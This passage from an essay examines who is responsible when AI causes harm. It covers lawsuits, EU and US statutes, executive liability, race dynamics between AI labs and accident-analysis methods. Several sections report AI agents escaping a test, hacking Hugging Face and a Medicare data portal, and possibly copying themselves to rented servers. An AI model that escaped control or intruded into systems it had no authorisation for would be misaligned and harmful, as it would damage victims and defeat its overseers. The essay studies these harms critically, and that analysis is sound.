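Negligence may become easier to prove. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who expects that proving such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". That helps the next victim, but a court would still have to decide how many barriers a careful company would have built to prevent an escape. Strict liability avoids that question, which is the main reason to prefer it. Its drawback is that a company could be held liable for an accident during a test that everyone agrees it should have run, and some developers might respond by testing less. A legislature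 that adopted strict liability would therefore need to require the tests separately.

California was the first government to sue, and it relied on other laws. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. Bonta gave a system-level explanation and still named a defendant. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, which is much closer to the use of system-level explanation that critics fear.

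IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the suit names two OpenAI organisations, leaves room for 100 unnamed defendants, and has not led to any court ruling on the allegations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI reported more than 80 incidents to the attorney general. If a court counted each incident as one violation by each named defendant, the penalties would total little more than $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. The state also seeks an order changing OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits, and these could matter much more than the penalties.

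Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. An agent that had copied itself to a rented server and paid its own bills might have no identifiable owner. Lopez knows of no documented case, but if one appeared, there would be no one to sue under any of these doctrines until someone had traced where the agent came from.

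### Statutes that settle who answers

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The statute creates no new liability, so a plaintiff must still prove negligence or some other ground for the claim, and Weil's difficulty remains.

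The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. In the hospital case, the vendor would be the provider and the hospital the deployer. The Act lists emergency triage of patients as a high-risk use. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the provider must manage risks, document the system and monitor how it performs after sale. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and report serious problems. Under a separate duty, the AI company, as the provider of a general-purpose model, must give the vendor the information it needs to build on the model safely. A hospital that substantially modified the tool could become a provider.

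These roles would make it harder for the vendor and the hospital each to assume the other was checking the threshold. But they come with regulatory fines, not compensation for the patient. The European Commission proposed separate rules on liability for AI but withdrew them in 2025.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm from a defect. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so the patient might be able to claim against both the vendor and the AI company. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. If the manufacturer is outside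 the EU, the claimant can claim against an importer or another business inside it. Each member state has to write these rules into its own law.

The directive would help the patient much more than it would help Hugging Face. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it excludes property used solely for professional purposes. If an AI agent entered a company's servers, the company would have to rely on its contracts or on ordinary negligence law.

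Contracts can also change who finally pays. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider's updated commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. An injured patient has not agreed to those terms and can still sue the provider. But if the terms also require the customer to reimburse the provider, the hospital may end up paying for a fault in a model it could not inspect or change.

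### Duties on named executives

After the 2008 financial crisis, British legislators found that senior bankers could plausibly say the failures had happened in somebody else's department. Under the senior managers regime, which began in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, a firm must give the regulator a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

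In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank, and in 2023 it also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised its main supplier adequately, and that he had relied too readily on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. A hospital executive with a similar duty could not have just assumed that the vendor had retested the triage tool.

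The American doctrine of the responsible corporate officer is harsher. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after rodents contaminated food in a company warehouse. He knew of the problem and had left it to subordinates. The Court held that an officer can be guilty of this kind of offence, even without intending to break the law, if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent it has a defence. Park was fined $250, but the offence can also carry a prison sentence.

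Both rules largely answer the objection that companies shelter their executives. But an executive who could be punished for a problem may prefer not to hear about it, a drawback that supporters of a just culture would recognise. The British rule is better in this respect, because a manager who asked for bad news and acted on it can show that they took reasonable steps.

Neither rule applies to AI developers as such. The British one covers only finance, and the American one covers only certain offences, mostly involving public health and safety. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes an October 2026 Senate bill that would come closer to doing so. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to build reasonable safeguards for an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Senator Chris Murphy said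 that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time".

### OpenAI before an Australian inquiry

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics in a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI said the model had not accessed any personal health records. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney and apologised. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to attend.

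The case met most of Bovens's requirements for accountability. Kwon had to explain the delay, and said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Any consequences were up to the government, which was considering whether to make reporting compulsory and whether the intrusion had broken Australian law.

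The hearing also gives some support to List and Pettit's view that a company can be reasoned with. When committee members said OpenAI should have gone straight to ministers, Kwon agreed. He said the company would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident, and that it had told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. This is one case, which the company itself reported, but it is a change of conduct in response to criticism. However, the committee depended on OpenAI for the facts, and Kwon accepted that the Medicare intrusion might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

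He was less specific about who had decided to wait. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said "People were thinking about this as a technical situation", so they had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The company accepted the criticism, but "people" does not identify who held the information between August and 10 September, or whose job it was to pass it on. Under a rule like the British one, OpenAI would have had to give a regulator that person's name before the intrusion.

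## Whether anyone has a duty to act when the danger comes from competition and incentives

British regulators can require a bank to name a responsible manager because the bank has managers and must obey its regulators. No board or chief executive is in charge of a race between AI companies. Each company controls its own models, but none controls the pressure to release before its rivals do. A critic could therefore accept that hospitals and companies have duties and still maintain that nobody has a duty to do anything about the race.

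### Risks that one actor can't remove

In 2019, people who worked on AI policy mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before a harm. They wanted analysts to consider structural risk as well, which can arise when a technology changes the incentives around it, or when existing incentives push people to build or use it dangerously.

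Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system in 1914. On one interpretation, interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a crisis into a world war. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them. They acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If better data analysis lets one state track another's missile submarines, the second state may fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. This could happen even if its aims are defensive and neither side uses AI in the fighting.

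Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by imagining a change in one agent's behaviour. Stopping a malicious user, or making an engineer more careful, could greatly reduce the chance of misuse or an accident. For many structural risks, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

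One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own examples doesn't quite fit their account, because it shows that a risk can have structural causes and still be within one company's control. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car detected her in time to brake, but engineers had switched off emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Those pressures explain the decision, and other engineers might have made the same one. But leaving emergency braking on would have prevented this death, and Uber's management could have ordered it.

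Calling a risk "structural" can hide the question of whether anyone acted wrongly. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that the word suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument doesn't imply that. Even if a risk would remain after one company changed its conduct, whether that company ought to have behaved better is still an open question.

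### How two companies can both end up worse off

Suppose AI companies A and B share a market worth 12 units of profit. Each has a new model and can either test it for three more months (careful) or release it now (fast). If they choose the same pace, each earns 6. If only one is fast, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. Each fast release also risks a serious incident that would drive customers away from both companies, and this risk costs each of them 3 on average.

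| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | A: 6, B: 6 | A: −1, B: 7 |
| A fast | A: 7, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 4 in profit by going fast and loses 3 to the added risk, for a net gain of 1. B faces the same choice, so both go fast and earn nothing, although each would have earned 6 if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though both companies calculate correctly.

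The sums show only that each company is serving its own interests. When A goes fast, it gains 1 and B loses 7, and the table doesn't count harm to the public, who might suffer most in a serious incident. Few people would think a factory was justified in polluting a river because doing so saved it a little money.

A small change to the payoffs would end this dilemma. If a regulator charged a fast company 2, or if caution attracted customers and recruits worth 2, each company would do better to be careful whatever the other did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes caution attracting recruits. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and he claims that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice.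 The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates may praise the practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

In the first table, one company's caution still reduces the danger, because one fast release is less dangerous than two. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were more concerned with cases where one company's caution hardly helps. Suppose instead that the danger is the same whether one company releases fast or both do, and that it lowers each company's payoff by 6.

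| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | A: 6, B: 6 | A: −4, B: 4 |
| A fast | A: 4, B: −4 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B is fast, caution lowers A's payoff by 4 and prevents nothing, so A goes fast too. But if B is careful, A gets 6 by being careful and only 4 by going fast. Neither company wants to race, and each does so only because it expects the other to. Each needs assurance that the other will be careful, and A can provide some by letting outsiders check how it tests its models. Real companies don't know their payoffs this precisely, and two companies might disagree about which table describes their situation.

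### The argument from inability

A sceptic can argue that nobody has a duty to end such a race:

1. An actor has a duty to do something only if it is able to do it.
2. No single actor can remove the danger, since the others would go on racing.
3. So no single actor has a duty to remove it.
4. The companies could remove it together, but they are not a group agent, because they have no common procedure for making decisions, and only agents can have duties.
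5. So nobody has a duty to remove it.

Most philosophers accept some version of the first step, usually stated as "ought implies can". The second step leaves out governments. Within one country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives for every company at once, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle is usually that regulators lack resources and competence. A government that could fund its regulator but chooses not to can't claim that it is unable to act.

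The second step is much more plausible between countries, because there is no authority above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from their speed, but an adversary could say the same about the United States.

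Even if every step of the argument is sound, it shows only that a company has no duty to end a race it can't end alone. The company may still have a duty to make the race less dangerous, or to help its competitors agree to slow down.

### Strangers who ought to organise

The philosopher Virginia Held challenged the fourth step in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). In one of her examples, three strangers find a man trapped in a collapsed building, can't agree on how to free him, and let him die. Held argued that if the right action is obvious to any reasonable person, we can blame a collection of strangers for not taking it. If it isn't obvious, we may still be able to blame them for not organising into a group that could decide what to do.

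AI companies are better placed than these strangers in some ways, because they have years to act and already know one another. But the strangers lose little by cooperating, whereas a company that slows down may lose its market, and competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The sceptic can also repeat the fourth step. If three strangers with no decision procedure can't decide to free the man, it is hard to see how they can collectively decide to organise.

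Stephanie Collins avoids this difficulty by assigning the duty to individuals. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), she accepts that duties require ability and that only agents can hold them, so an unorganised crowd has no duties. But each member can take steps towards forming a group with a decision procedure, and that group would then have the duty to act. These steps have to respond to what others do. A bystander who shouts "take the other end of this beam" should start lifting if somebody comes, and try something else if nobody does.

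An AI company can propose common limits, let outsiders verify its conduct, and ask a legislature to bind every company, without a rival's permission. Collins's duty is therefore a good answer to the argument from inability. But a company under this duty could attend meetings for years and say that it had tried. A step is better evidence of a real attempt if the company gives something up to take it, or if it makes it safer for other companies to follow.

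Forming the group is also only a start. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that collective rules need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring compliance and political means of punishing violations. One company can help with the monitoring, but it can't punish a competitor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that nations have sometimes met all these requirements.

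### Young's four criteria, and the worry about blame

Collins's duty could fall on a great many people, and so could the shared duty to change a harmful process in Young's social connection model. Young gave four criteria for working out how much a particular person or organisation should do:

- Power: how much influence does it have over the process? A leading AI developer has a lot, as do its main chip supplier and its government.
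- Privilege: does it benefit from the process, and could it change its conduct without hardship? Executives and large shareholders usually could.
- Interest: does it have a strong reason to want change? The people whom the process harms often do, so Young thought they shared the duty too.
- Collective ability: does it belong to an organisation that can already act together, such as a union, a professional body or an investors' group?

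On these criteria, the largest developers and the governments that could regulate them have to do the most. A company's engineers might also have to do a good deal, because they are hard to replace and could act together. An ordinary user has an interest in safe AI but little power, and might do enough by supporting a sensible law.

Young didn't think we should blame people merely for taking part in such a process, partly because blame makes them defensive. This view is convenient for the powerful, because under it a chief executive and a teenager who uses the company's chatbot share the responsibility and neither is guilty. Martha Nussbaum raised a version of this objection in her foreword to Young's book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She argued that if people never become guilty by neglecting the duty, they can go on neglecting it indefinitely.

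Young partly answered this. She kept ordinary liability and thought that people who did nothing about an injustice deserved criticism, though not blame. She also warned against treating social processes as forces of nature, as an executive does when saying that the market left no choice. But criticism without blame is a mild response to a company that could have helped and refused. Nussbaum argues more convincingly that if a company has a duty to act this year and ignores it, people can blame it next year. They would be blaming it for failing to help organise the other companies, which is a lesser charge than having caused the race.

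### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in earlier versions to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and made the promise depend on competitors.

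Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. It does not promise to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the most worrying case. Version 3.4 of the policy, issued in July, still included an appendix on competitors.

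Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. It argues that if a responsible developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

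Anthropic therefore cited the structure as a reason not to bind itself. It could stop training a model tomorrow, so it can't argue that it is unable to. It argues instead that stopping alone would do no good and might do harm. Company A is in much the same position in the second table when B is fast. This argument depends on predictions about what rivals would do and how much good Anthropic does by staying near the front. The predictions may be right, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in them. Thezvi objects that when Anthropic races to set an example, it also induces others to race.

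Anthropic may not be able to meet some of the earlier requirements alone. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic can't have a duty to meet that standard alone, but it can work towards it and report its progress to the public.

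Anthropic can still do plenty on its own, and it has kept some commitments that don't depend on what its competitors do. It promises to maintain its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to keep a designated officer in charge of carrying out the policy. It hopes the reports will also draw public attention to the gap between its own measures and those it recommends for the whole industry. Drawing that attention would be a modest step of the kind Collins has in mind.

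### Altman's complaint about conditional responsibility

At a San Francisco conference in September 2026, Sam Altman criticised firms for saying "we will only be responsible if other companies are responsible", Financial Express reported. He rejected competition as an excuse for inaction. His criticism fits Anthropic's promise to delay much better than it fits the rest of the company's policy.

It is also too sweeping. In the second table, "I'll be careful if you will" is a sensible offer, and a company that makes it credibly may end the race. But it becomes an excuse if the company does nothing to find out whether its rivals would accept or to show them it is sincere.

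OpenAI could also take some steps alone. It published its first misalignment reports that week, and Altman had just announced that it would not sell shares to the public that year, calling a sale ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". He said OpenAI felt no pressure to sell. But Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* points out that new capabilities can help justify a share sale, so postponing one may weaken an incentive to hurry.

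### The pacing plan and its evaluators

Earlier that month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had treated competition as a reason to act. He wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and that every leading AI company should behave as if the Hugging Face intrusion had happened to it. His plan has three parts:

- each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents;
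- companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

A single company can do only the first part alone, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone. Amodei accepts that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, but a company can ask for that support. In his November essay he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their successors without people in control), and pace frontier development.

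The evaluators could give rivals the assurance missing from the second table. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace. According to Prothom Alo, Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, so Anthropic's unilateral step drew at least a promise from its competitor.

Keeping the promise has been harder. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Thezvi credits both companies for letting evaluators in but judges that they are not providing the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. This is one critic's assessment. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but either company could reduce that concern on its own by setting strict confidentiality terms for the evaluators.

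In his first essay, Amodei links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the public letter of that name. Publicly calling for coordination is another way to treat the structure as a reason to act, and anyone can do it alone. It also takes little effort, so an executive who signed such a letter would still have most of Collins's duty to fulfil.

In the November essay, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop, regardless of what competitors did, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. The promise leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement, which is another reason to have evaluators who can publicly disagree with the company.

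### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces much of its wording. The signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company commits, whether or not the law requires it, to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the work.

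No company can use its competitors as an excuse under this wording, because none of the duties depends on what the others do. But none of the four measures limits how fast a company may develop its models, so all six companies could comply fully and still race each other.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. A company that hears that a rival has passed an audit therefore can't be sure how demanding the audit was, and may still feel it has to hurry.

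The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could be the start of the organised group that Held thought strangers ought to form. To act as a group, they would need a way to settle disagreements and to deal with a member that broke an agreement. Until then, each company can still appoint its own committee and publish its auditor's findings.

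## Whether analysing the whole system leaves too many causes to act on

A system-level account lists so many causes that an official may not know where to start, even after accepting that companies, regulators and governments all have duties. Safety researchers raised this objection long before critics of system-level accounts of AI did, and one of those researchers had done more than almost anyone to make investigators look beyond the individual.

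### James Reason's second thoughts

James Reason, who made the idea of a just culture prominent, also created the Swiss cheese model, probably the best-known picture of organisational accidents. Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as the nurse accepting a wrong rating. Others are latent conditions that designers or managers created earlier, such as the high threshold and the missing review.

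Reason thought latent conditions were better targets than active failures, because people can find and fix them before anything goes wrong. But he worried about how far investigators were taking the idea. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history and defence of the model, quotes his 1997 remark that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote in time and place. In 1999 he proposed judging each kind of cause, from the individual to the societal, by how much it helps people to understand accidents, predict them and, above all, prevent them.

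*Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (Young, Shorrock and colleagues, 2004) reports James Reason's complaints about remote factors from two conference talks he had given by 2003. He argued that these factors have little causal specificity, meaning that the same factor could lead to many different accidents or to none. They are mostly intractable and outside the control of the people who manage the system. Many systems share them, and more exhaustive inquiries find more of them. They are also present on normal days as well as on the day of the accident.

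The last complaint is the most damaging to system-level explanation. If every hospital is short of money, the shortage can't explain why one hospital harmed a patient and another did not. Similarly, every leading AI company faces competition, so competition alone can't explain why one company's agent escaped from a test and another's did not.

### The Bangkok overrun

Young and colleagues argue that the search for latent conditions had become dogmatic. Their main example is a Boeing 747 that landed at Bangkok in very heavy rain in September 1999. The captain told the first officer to abandon the landing. About four seconds later, the captain pulled back the thrust levers without saying why or taking control. The aircraft landed too far along the runway, slid on the water and ran off the end, though nobody on board reported a serious injury.

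The Australian investigators used Reason's model and found deficiencies in the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues reply that the inquiry should have concentrated on why the captain changed his mind, which went against his training and experience. They also claim that if his act was irrational, the latent failures are all irrelevant.

That claim is too strong. A crew better prepared for a flooded runway might have stopped in time even after the captain's mistake. Young and colleagues also suggest that he was under stress, almost certainly tired and perhaps panicking. Tiredness depends partly on rosters, so an investigator who pursued their explanation could end up questioning the airline's managers again. But Young and colleagues are right that investigators have missed something important if they rewrite the training manual without learning why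 the pilot did what he did.

Their paper also contains a good counterexample to the idea that latent conditions, which can be old or created by people far from the accident, are hard to act on. The train that crashed at Waterfall, south of Sydney, in 2003 had a pedal that was supposed to stop it if the driver became incapacitated. The inquiry found that the weight of a driver's legs could hold the pedal down. This flaw had existed long before the crash, but it was specific, and the railway could correct it.

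### Causes that everyone shares

Reason's point about normal days is correct about explanation, but it doesn't show that shared causes are poor targets for prevention. Suppose 100 hospitals use the triage tool and none of them has a second reader. Each year the tool underrates 20 seriously ill patients at each hospital, and one in ten of them suffers lasting harm, which makes 200 patients harmed a year. An investigator who compared the best hospitals with the worst would find no difference in second readers. Yet if second readers caught four out of five wrong ratings, introducing them everywhere would reduce the total from 200 to 40.

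The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the same argument in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). He wrote that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing the sick with the healthy would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was genetic. A cause can be worth removing even when it is neither unique to an accident nor the accident's main cause.

A long list of causes is also more manageable because some are better targets than others. In 1984 a toxic gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During routine cleaning, a worker had failed to insert a device that would have kept water out of a tank of chemicals. Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that preventing this error would not have made the plant safe. The operators had switched off alarms and the tanks' refrigeration to save money, and the equipment for neutralising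 escaped gas could handle only much smaller leaks, so another error could have started a disaster the next month.

Leveson's argument suggests ranking causes by whether fixing them would still help if the next accident began differently. Inserting the device would have blocked one route to the disaster, whereas working refrigeration would have made several routes less dangerous. This ranking does not answer Reason's complaint about control. The plant's managers could have turned the refrigeration back on, but they could not have revived the weak market for their pesticides, which was one reason they were cutting costs.

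### Where an investigator stops

Any cause has causes of its own. The nurse accepted the rating because there was no second reader, there was no second reader because management had ended the review to save money, and the budget was tight because of a decision in a ministry. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding the causes of an accident afterwards depends on a pragmatic "stop-rule" for ending the analysis. Investigators typically stop when they reach a cause that is familiar enough to serve as an explanation and that they know how to fix. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, adds an emotional motive in *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, citing Nietzsche's observation that tracing the unknown to something familiar relieves and comforts us.

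Rasmussen also pointed out that the right place to stop tracing causes depends on the purpose. Someone assigning responsibility stops at a person who made an error and was in control of their actions, while someone trying to prevent the next accident continues until they find a change that would break the causal chain. A licensing body and a safety engineer could therefore both be right to stop at different points in the triage case.

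An inquiry that looks only at components also needs a stop rule. Young and colleagues would stop closer to the captain than the Australian investigators did, and they need a reason for stopping there. The objection that system-level analysis has no natural end is true of all causal analysis. It is a fair criticism of an analyst who never chooses where to stop, or who stops at a cause that nobody can change.

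Ending an investigation once it finds a cause with a known remedy keeps it short, but favours the remedies that people already have. For *What You Find Is Not Always What You Fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden. They found that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which a practical remedy was already available. A problem that nobody yet knows how to solve may then be left out of the report, and nobody will be asked to work on it. This is a particular drawback in AI, where many problems are new.

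### A boundary and an owner

Carlucci and colleagues, who looked for missing duties in a generic AI developer, explicitly chose to end their analysis at the company's boundary. The theft of a developer's secrets is a loss for the developer, while the uncontrolled spread of what was stolen is a loss for society. They wrote that conflating these two levels would make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements". They accept that the developer's perspective appears to understate the stakes.

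Once the system being analysed has a defined boundary, analysts can state requirements that somebody is able to meet. One is that a company's safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the model it has deployed. A developer can act on this because it controls both the safeguards and the deployment. The observation that competition encourages haste may be true, but it doesn't give a company's safety team a requirement to meet.

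A long list of causes is therefore usable if each one is assigned to someone with the power to change it. The hospital can lower the threshold today while the vendor works on its testing, and neither has to establish first which mattered more. Causes outside the boundary of the analysis need a separate one, done for whoever controls them. A legislature could commission an analysis of how to control developers' incentives, which would produce different requirements from those in Carlucci and colleagues' study. Without it, no analysis would cover competition.

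### What hospitals recommend after accidents

Hospitals provide the best evidence on what investigators recommend in practice. After a serious incident, many carry out a root cause analysis, a structured review meant to find underlying causes and propose remedies. If looking at the whole system overwhelmed investigators, one might expect their reports to contain many ambitious proposals about culture and funding.

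Researchers often grade the proposals on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Strong actions change equipment or procedures to make an error difficult or impossible. Medium actions include extra staff, better software and checklists. Weak actions, such as training, new policies and warning labels, rely on people to remember or notice something. A lock that kept the triage tool off after every model update until someone had retested the threshold would count as strong. A memo telling nurses to be careful would count as weak, and restoring the second reader probably would too, because the scale classes double checks as weak.

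In *Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis*, Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 root cause analyses from eight years at a large American academic medical centre. The teams proposed solutions in only 106 of them, but those contained 731 solutions, about seven each. The most common were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reinforcement of an existing policy (15.2%). Several types of incident recurred despite repeated analyses.

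Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are Root Cause Analyses Recommendations Effective and Sustainable?*, examined all 227 analyses of the most serious incidents in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015. An expert graded only 8% of the 1,137 recommendations as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. Of the analyses, 72% contained no strong recommendation.

These figures suggest that the analyses were not systemic enough. Training and policy reminders are aimed at individual staff, and they are cheap and familiar, as we would expect from Rasmussen's stop rule. Hibbert and colleagues recommend more independence, more expertise in human factors and more direct observation of the work. But the researchers graded the teams' remedies without grading the diagnoses behind them. A team might have understood that the ward was understaffed and recommended training because it had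 no power to hire anyone. It is also unclear why 196 of the American analyses offered no solutions. The teams may have been overwhelmed or may have found nothing to correct.

A small study by Canham and colleagues (2018), *Integrating Systemic Accident Analysis into Patient Safety Incident Investigation Practices*, compared the two approaches. A hospital had already carried out a root cause analysis of a medication error, and two researchers then analysed the same error using STAMP with 21 healthcare workers. The hospital's remedies were aimed at individuals, while the STAMP analysis led participants to consider changes to the system's design. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the tractability objection were right. However, the study covered only one incident, the STAMP group had more people and expert help, and the study did not show that the hospital carried out the new remedies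 or that they worked.

The grades are also predictions, so Hibbert and colleagues' figures don't show that exactly 8% of the recommendations would have made patients safer. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2018) studied how hospital teams chose their safety measures and questioned whether a ranking borrowed from industry transfers easily to healthcare, where a supposedly weak measure may be useful.

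### Why practitioners avoid the systemic methods

Critics can point out that a method won't prevent accidents if nobody uses it. For *Systemic Accident Analysis* (2013), Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson interviewed 42 safety experts from ten countries, in industries including rail, aviation and shipping, about the gap between research and practice. Some practitioners had not heard of the systemic methods. Others doubted that anyone had validated them, or thought they took too much time and training. The need to establish liability could also discourage their use, since they are of little help to employers or insurers who want to identify who was at fault.

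Most of these complaints are about the effort STAMP takes and how unfamiliar it is, not about having too many causes. But they support a modest version of the objection, because an investigator with two weeks and no training may do better with a simpler tool. The following year, Underwood and Waterson analysed the 2007 derailment at Grayrigg in England with STAMP and two other methods, one of them based on Reason's Swiss cheese model. They judged that all three took a systems approach, and that STAMP reflected systems theory most clearly but the other two presented their findings more succinctly. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still a viable choice.

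Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model on similar grounds, arguing that its simple picture lets managers, engineers and regulators with different training discuss an accident together. They also report a survey by Thomas Perneger (2005) which shows that people can find the model easy to use and still overlook a good remedy. He asked health professionals who were comfortable with the model what its parts meant. Only about half recognised the arrow through the holes as a path towards an accident. Most understood that mending a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding another barrier.

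### The opposite complaint from behavioural science

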